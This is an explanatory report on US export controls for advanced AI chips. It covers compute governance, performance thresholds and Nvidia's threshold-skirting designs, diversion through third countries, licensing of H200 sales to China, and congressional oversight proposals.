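# Export controls on advanced AI chips: design, circumvention, detection and verification

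## AI chips, how they reach buyers, and who controls their export

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022, mainly to limit the AI models China could train and run, and has rewritten them several times since. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Reuters called the 2022 controls the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China, and reported that people often compare the rules to the US tax code because they are complex and change often.

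### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer Blackwell series. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and a big model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve, and running the model uses the resulting weights to compute answers. Both require a computer to multiply and add these numbers repeatedly. An ordinary processor handles a few calculations at a time, whereas an AI chip performs thousands in parallel and draws its data from very fast memory mounted next to it.

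Computing power, or compute, is one of the main ingredients of an AI system, along with data and algorithms. A government that wanted to slow a rival could in principle restrict any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, makes the case for restricting compute. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or operate inconspicuously. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their capabilities. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Once someone has copied a dataset or learned a training method, the original holder cannot take it back, and it can cross a border without customs officers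 seeing it.

Compute is hard to withhold because a customer can use a chip without possessing it. Such remote access usually means renting chips in someone else's data center and using them over a network. The November 2026 rule deals mostly with remote access.

The argument for controlling compute also rests partly on how few companies can make it. The Lawfare version of GovAI's text extends this point to chip design tools, chipmaking machines and the data centers that house the chips. *What makes compute usage regulation promising for AI governance?* adds that excludability is inherent to compute, while the industry's current concentration could change.

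### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. AMD is its main American competitor, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers. Huawei is the leading designer in China. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced products, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that makes the most advanced kind.

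A finished logic chip is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips designed to move data in and out quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all HBM. A packager then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a common base and connects them. TSMC does much of this work, as do some specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor, known as outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs). The export controls also cover factories, memory and packaging, under separate provisions.

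Only a few companies matter in the stages before sale, but many more are involved in selling the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build the chips into complete servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. Still others buy through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

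The chips are finally installed in a data center. Its operator may be an AI developer, or a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that rents out the machines. As a result, one firm often owns the chips while another trains models on them, sometimes from a different country.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends diversion. Diversion means moving a controlled good to a destination, user or use that its export did not permit. Knowledge is interpreted broadly, so a seller that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions and may not protect itself by avoiding the answers. Smugglers exploit this resale stage of the supply chain. A foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but proving what it did may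 require company records or an inspection abroad, and American officials generally need another government's cooperation to obtain either.

### Measuring a chip, and a quantity of chips

To control chips above a certain power, a regulator needs a measure of power. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

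The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises roughly twice that speed for a mode that skips zeros in suitable data, but the regulations exclude that mode from the calculation.

Multiplying by bit length largely cancels out the effect of number format on speed, since chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 is again about 15,800. Where a chip's results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

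The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a data center's chips and sets a threshold of 12 million. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

A chip count that mixes old and new models is a poor measure of total compute, so analysts who estimate national stockpiles or smuggled quantities tend to use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell series, has a TPP of about 36,000, so one B200 equals roughly 2.3 H100e and a shipment of 10,000 equals about 23,000 H100e.

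Both measures are based on peak speed alone, so they leave out other factors that affect performance. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it runs large models noticeably better because it has much more memory and faster access to it. Peak speed also doesn't reflect how busy a chip is or how well its owner has connected it to other chips.

### The legal machinery

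The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, uses that authority to oversee exports of civilian goods with military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS often changes the EAR through interim final rules, such as the November 2026 rule, which bind companies immediately while the public can still comment. The November rule uses "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, as a footnote in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains.

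The EAR sort goods by control number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether a shipment then needs a license depends on where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

Licensing applies to more than the first sale. If a Californian company ships a server to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian recipient then gives it to another Malaysian firm or puts it to a different use, that is a transfer (in-country). Any of the three may require a license from BIS, even though no American takes part in the second or third.

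The example begins in California, but many AI chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server builder may assemble them into servers there and ship them straight to a customer elsewhere in Asia. The United States claims jurisdiction over these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods produced with US technology or tools. Practically every advanced foundry depends on American equipment and design software, so the rule covers nearly all AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule's version for advanced computing when it rewrote the rest in November.

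A license requirement allows exports that officials approve, and they decide according to a review policy that BIS publishes in advance. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, while under a presumption of approval they grant the license unless there is a strong reason not to. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS (2023) revised the controls a year after their introduction, setting a presumption of denial for China and other embargoed countries and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Reuters reports that, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the government approved shipments of nearly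 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies may have received fewer chips than were approved.

Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Belarus, Cuba, Lebanon and Nicaragua, among others. China includes Hong Kong for these purposes. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately and usually treat it the same way.

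Exporters also need a license to ship chips to some countries outside D:5. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries covered by the license requirement at about 40 before BIS added five more in November. Since November 2023, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance last May, a license has also been necessary to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm itself is located. Supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a license.

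BIS uses the Entity List to name organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under license, and suppliers generally treat a listing as a reason to stop selling. Reuters reports that in November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Officials had investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Until that month, companies in Singapore could generally buy advanced chips for their data centers without a license.

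BIS administers these controls, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review license applications. The November rule had an unusual origin. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

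### What officials say the controls are for

Nearly every official account of the controls puts military use first. BIS explained in 2023 that the original controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. The reasoning is that advanced chips train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS also said that China aims to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and that AI models are a means to that goal.

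BIS follows the same logic in its November 2026 rule, which again lists weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, along with cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of online shops and social media, from the new limits on rented compute because, BIS says, they do not pose the same threat.

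The controls also aim to preserve America's technological lead. The 2018 statute treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security, so in the official view the technological and military aims are hard to separate. Politicians state this aim more directly. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule, saying it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

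Officials have also presented the controls as a limit on dangerous AI, by which they mostly mean dangerous capabilities in an adversary's hands. They went furthest with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which BIS extended the controls from chips to the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald, who are outside government, see a broader safety purpose. They regard the controls as a way to shape how frontier AI develops, and the methods for checking compliance as practice for a future international agreement.

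US export policy also has a commercial aim. In 2023 BIS wrote that it had tried not to undercut US technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade, and in its 2026 announcement it spoke of promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes. An official may therefore have grounds in stated policy for either granting or refusing a license for a large foreign data center.

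## Choosing which chips, destinations and buyers need a license

BIS makes four choices when it writes a chip control: how powerful a chip must be to need a license, which countries the rule covers, which buyers it covers wherever they are, and how officials should judge license applications. It has revised all four since 2022, sometimes because companies found a legal way around the rules and sometimes because an administration wanted to allow more chip exports.

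### The technical threshold

The October 2022 rule created the control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022). A chip fell under 3A090 if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, had a TPP of about 4,990 and a 600 GB/s link, so BIS had in effect set the thresholds just low enough to cover it.

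Interconnect matters because no single chip can train a large model. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to share intermediate results at every step and sit idle when the links between them are slow. BIS therefore targeted chips that a buyer could combine into a supercomputer.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. It reduced the speed of their links to 400 GB/s but did not change their computing speed. Since a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could sell both to China without one.

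BIS closed this route in October 2023. It dropped interconnect and adopted performance density instead, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon, in square millimeters

Under the new test, a data center chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, however slow its links. It also needed one if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density condition was a precaution against a different workaround, in which a designer splits one powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and the buyer combines them.

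BIS set up a "gray zone" below those thresholds for chips with either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping such chips to China, and BIS could then require a license.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Its speed was roughly 1 percent below the gray zone. Nvidia gave it the H100's full link speed and faster memory than the H100 has. Fast memory especially helps in running models, because a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory as it produces an answer, and often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.7 times the speed of the H20, depending on the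 number format. The H20 still sold very well in China, partly because it beat most of what Chinese firms could make in volume and partly because customers wanted to keep using Nvidia's software.

The 2023 test did not measure memory speed, so the government restricted the H20 individually. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a license because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and it imposed the same requirement on AMD's MI308 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025). Nvidia understood the requirement to be indefinite, but the government allowed sales again in July.

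That reversal started an argument about what the threshold should be measured against. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser when the first rule came out, had rejected the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and wanted as large a lead as possible. John Moolenaar, in a letter described by Tom's Hardware, proposed a moving threshold slightly above the best chip that China can produce at scale. He thought it was a mistake to call the H20 weak compared with top American products, since Huawei could not match it, particularly on memory. Under his proposal, US firms could still compete for Chinese customers, but the threshold would depend on an estimate of Chinese production, which is hard for outsiders to measure and which Huawei has reasons to obscure.

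The Trump administration chose a third reference point in January 2026, when it set limits just above two chips already on sale in the United States, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), chips exported to China can qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s.

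The table applies each test to four Nvidia chips, even if the test predates the chip's release. Link speeds are for NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 | 15,800 |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
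| **October 2022:** license if TPP ≥ 4,800 and interconnect ≥ 600 GB/s | License | No license | No license | License |
| **October 2023:** license if TPP ≥ 4,800, or TPP ≥ 1,600 and density ≥ 5.92 | License | License | No license (license by individual notice from April 2025) | License |
| **January 2026:** case-by-case review for China if TPP < 21,000 and memory bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s | Within limits | Within limits | Within limits | Within limits |

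Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both of the January 2026 limits.

If the threshold is a published number, an exporter can tell from a chip's data sheet whether it needs a license. However, a designer can also use the number to build the best chip that doesn't need one, as Nvidia did twice. Individual notices are harder to design around, but a company may not learn that it needs a license until it has built the product and taken orders.

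Per-chip limits also don't cap a buyer's total computing power. When President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, Moolenaar argued in a letter that progress in AI depends on aggregate computing power, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. A buyer with enough permitted chips can match a smaller number of forbidden ones, though this takes more electricity and engineering. To limit the total, a regulator also has to control the number of chips.

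### The countries

The first rule mainly concerned China and Macau. BIS then saw Chinese firms using third countries to obtain or access controlled goods, and in October 2023 it extended the license requirement to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list.

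In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration gave up on lists of risky countries and required a license for the most advanced chips everywhere. This was the AI Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries within the worldwide requirement:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, formed the first tier. Companies based there could generally receive chips without a license under an exception.
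- China and the other embargoed countries formed the last tier, where BIS would presume to refuse.
- Nearly everyone else was in the middle. BIS set a national allowance of about 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or some 50,000 H100s per country. Data center operators that met security conditions could obtain more, and small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year needed no license.

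The rule addressed the quantity problem by capping how much compute a country could accumulate, as well as classifying chips by speed. It put Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and several NATO members, such as Poland, in the middle tier. US allies objected, as did Nvidia and other technology companies.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it then left the text in the regulations for 18 months. During that time, the EAR formally required a license for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced the requirement only for roughly the countries on the 2023 list and for companies headquartered in embargoed countries.

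Reuters describes the delay as a gap that let data centers multiply in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them. But the gap existed before the delay, since chip exports to Singapore had not needed a license under the 2023 rule either. The Diffusion Rule would have closed the gap if BIS had enforced it.

Officials knew where the problem was well before they acted. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, which it planned to issue together with the formal rescission, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Trade data at the time showed a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia. The final rule came 16 months later. The list changed in the meantime. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Norway and South Africa would be on it, according to The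 Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS said it chose these countries because their risk of diversion is higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened measures against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

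Officials will judge applications for the five countries case by case. They will consider US security and foreign policy, how well each country's export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). A company in Malaysia could therefore be refused a license because of its government's record, even if the company itself has complied with the rules.

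No license is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can keep adding chips to its data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The supplier must report every such license-free shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will have a running record of where these chips went, compiled by the suppliers themselves.

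The exemption matches an approach that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described to Congress in June 2025, according to the Bangkok Post. He said allies could buy AI chips as long as approved American companies operated the data center and the cloud service connected to it.

Law firms differ on whether the UAE's license requirement is new. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the UAE among the destinations with a new requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists only the other five and treats the UAE as a carryover from July. The difference comes from how BIS wrote its July rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS moved the UAE into a group of favored countries, which would normally have ended the license requirement, but said it would keep enforcing the requirement there except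 for approved recipients. For the most advanced chips, the legal basis for this was the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. When BIS removed that text in November, it had to name the UAE separately to keep the existing arrangement, so the obligation is mostly the same in practice.

The UAE's government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and certain American ones can receive advanced chips without a license. The two Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. BIS said it intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

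The next table shows the license rules that have applied since 19 November 2026 to buyers with no parent company in an embargoed country. It does not cover the separate control on data centers that serve Chinese companies.

| Destination | License for the most advanced chips? | How officials judge applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for H200-class chips exported from the United States |
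| Other embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Other countries on the 2023 list, apart from the UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| UAE | Yes, except for approved recipients | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients, with monthly reports | Case by case |
| Most remaining countries | No | None needed |

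The old rules still applied to shipments already on their way if suppliers completed them within 30 days of publication. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it.

### The buyer's ownership

If license requirements depended only on destination, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in an uncontrolled country. To prevent this, BIS added an ownership test in November 2023, based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

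The Diffusion Rule accidentally made this requirement less clear. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the rule replaced the earlier requirements for the most advanced chips with a single worldwide requirement. It kept the ownership test as a separate provision only for less advanced chips. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a seller could argue that the ownership test for the most advanced chips had lapsed with it.

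BIS rejected that reading in guidance on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) presents the guidance as confirmation of an existing rule, but BIS had taken a year to issue it.

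In November, BIS interpreted the test even more broadly. The regulation requires a license for chips supplied "for" a company headquartered in an embargoed country, and BIS now says this has always included purchases on such a company's behalf. If a Singaporean intermediary buys servers on behalf of a Chinese company, the sale needs a license even if the Chinese company isn't named on the invoice. Holland & Knight notes that BIS told companies in violation of the requirement, including those that had read it more narrowly, to disclose their violations voluntarily.

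A buyer's headquarters is easier to check than the purpose of its purchase, but it doesn't always show who benefits. A Chinese founder can put a parent company in Singapore, and a Chinese investor can control a firm without owning most of it. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the new data center provisions as requiring sellers to look at both control and ownership, which means asking about shareholder agreements and boards as well as registration documents. The headquarters test can also catch a Chinese-owned business that serves only local customers and poses little risk.

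### The H200 policy and the terms of a license

The last choice is how BIS handles license applications, which is where the January 2026 rule made the largest change for China. The rule followed Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the H200 could be exported to approved Chinese customers. An exporter must certify that it meets a series of conditions to qualify for case-by-case review.

The volume cap is the most important of these. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Exporters count US shipments from the chip's first commercial sale, so a chip that sells well in the United States has a large allowance, which grows as long as US sales continue. On a literal reading,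 a chip made only for China, such as the H800, has no allowance, which removes the incentive to design such chips.

The exporter must also show that filling Chinese orders will not delay chips for American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. Congress had considered a similar idea a few weeks earlier. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a provision requiring chip companies to serve US buyers first, which Nvidia opposed, had supporters in both parties but was left out of the 2026 defense act.

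Before the chips leave the United States, an independent laboratory there must confirm their specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. This testing guards against an exporter shipping chips that are faster than it declared, but does not affect what happens to the chips in China.

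Under the KYC conditions, the buyer must describe how it will keep military and other prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it would need access to Chinese data centers to check some of them, and the rule does not provide for that.

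The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments from any other country remain under a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips going to China must first enter the United States, where they incur the tariff. Chips imported to support the US technology supply chain are exempt, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

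Trump had described the arrangement as a 25 percent share of revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 statute bars BIS from charging for licenses. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that an import tariff may avoid the ban on license fees. Some former officials had already criticized the administration over the H20 for trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue.

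### Approvals and deliveries

Licensing data are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 statute to publish the applications for China. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent. The approved chips amount to between 0.88 and 1.16 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many were AMD's MI325X, the faster of the two.

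Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. The Pentagon's list doesn't by itself prohibit chip sales, but it seems natural for a case-by-case review to be strict with the companies on it.

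Far fewer chips seem to have reached their buyers. The disclosures list large approved orders as "not shipped", including those for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Reuters also reported in May that none of the approved H200s had arrived, and in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

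Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of about $25,000 per chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. According to the same reporting, Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. The quarter's revenue is far too small to cover that many, so Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

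On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* and Republic World report her statement. Nvidia repeated it two days later, when the licensing data came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026). There is good evidence of the halt but not of the reason for it, and Kress did not say whether it was permanent.

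Chinese import limits are a plausible cause. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. The licensing policy has not changed, and Nvidia could resume shipments under any valid license if both it and Beijing wanted to. AMD said only that it complies with US export law.

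### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast had been trying to give Congress a say in these licenses for almost a year. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, as the administration prepared to approve the H200. The draft would require the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the license, much as they can with major arms sales. The president can veto such a resolution, so in practice Congress would need two-thirds majorities to stop a sale the White House wanted. The bill would more dependably ensure disclosure before the chips leave, whereas Mast's committee published its data months after the approvals.

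Roll Call reports that Mast defended the AI OVERWATCH Act in a public exchange with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, telling Sacks that he would advise the president against selling the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. In June, Mast offered the House a provision on licenses for chip exports to countries of concern (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Forkast reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included the AI OVERWATCH Act in its version of the annual defense bill, which it advanced by 18 votes to 9.

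The bill was not yet law in late November. Reuters reported on 26 November that several export control bills had gained momentum from the Nvidia scandal and might become part of the defense act that Congress expected to pass in December. Reuters named the Chip Security Act, which concerns the tracking of chips, but did not say whether the final text would keep the AI OVERWATCH Act. The previous year's defense act had lost its chip provision at a similar stage.

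### Broad or narrow controls

The Diffusion Rule required a license worldwide, which left no uncontrolled country for a smuggler to move to. Its replacement covers a short list of countries. This affects fewer sales, but BIS has to notice each new diversion route and add the country to the list. BIS has done this twice, in 2023 and 2026. The second time, the rule took at least 16 months from first draft to publication, much longer than a reseller needs to set up a company in a new country.

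Industry's main objection to broad controls is that they could drive customers away. Foreign governments and companies want American chips now, but they may turn to Chinese suppliers as those improve if licenses are slow or uncertain. US officials partly share this concern, since they want other countries to build their AI systems on American technology. Nvidia also argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Kress said the rules would have no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. That weakens the argument about lost sales, at least while demand exceeds supply, but not the longer-term worry that excluded customers will build up a Chinese competitor.

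The administrative objection seems stronger to me than the commercial one, at least for now.

The administrative objection is harder to answer. Staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and reviews lasting months cut the number of licenses BIS processed by about a quarter and delayed billions of dollars of exports, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A worldwide requirement would have sent more applications to the same officials, although the Diffusion Rule's exceptions for close partners and small orders would have made many of them unnecessary. The November rule adds less work because American companies, such as Oracle in Malaysia, need no license.

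The new rule isn't narrower in every respect. WilmerHale notes that the rule's data center threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders exported without a license. The comparison is loose, since the new threshold limits compute for Chinese companies and the old limit applied to sales to permitted buyers, but WilmerHale expects more companies to cross the new threshold.

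A short list can work only if BIS uses its new power to add countries quickly. To do that, it needs early signs that chips are taking a new route. The monthly reports will be of limited help because they cover only US-headquartered recipients in the five listed countries. A sudden rise in shipments to a sixth country would not appear in them.

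## Controlling the factories, memory and tools behind the chips

A license requirement for finished chips works only while the buyer has to import them. If a Chinese company can make comparable chips at home, or order them from a foreign foundry through a front company, BIS receives no license application to refuse. The United States therefore also controls chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory, and the services of foundries and packagers.

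Chinese firms can already design fast chips. In 2022 Biren released the BR100, with a peak speed of 1,024 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, slightly above the H100's 989. It was allegedly the fastest chip on the market at the time, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. But Biren needed TSMC to manufacture the chip, and after export restrictions cut off the supply, it never went into large-scale production.

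### Chipmaking equipment

A factory builds a chip in layers. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. The industry calls each generation of this process a "node" and labels it with a length, such as 16, 7 or 3 nanometers (nm). These numbers no longer match any physical dimension, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

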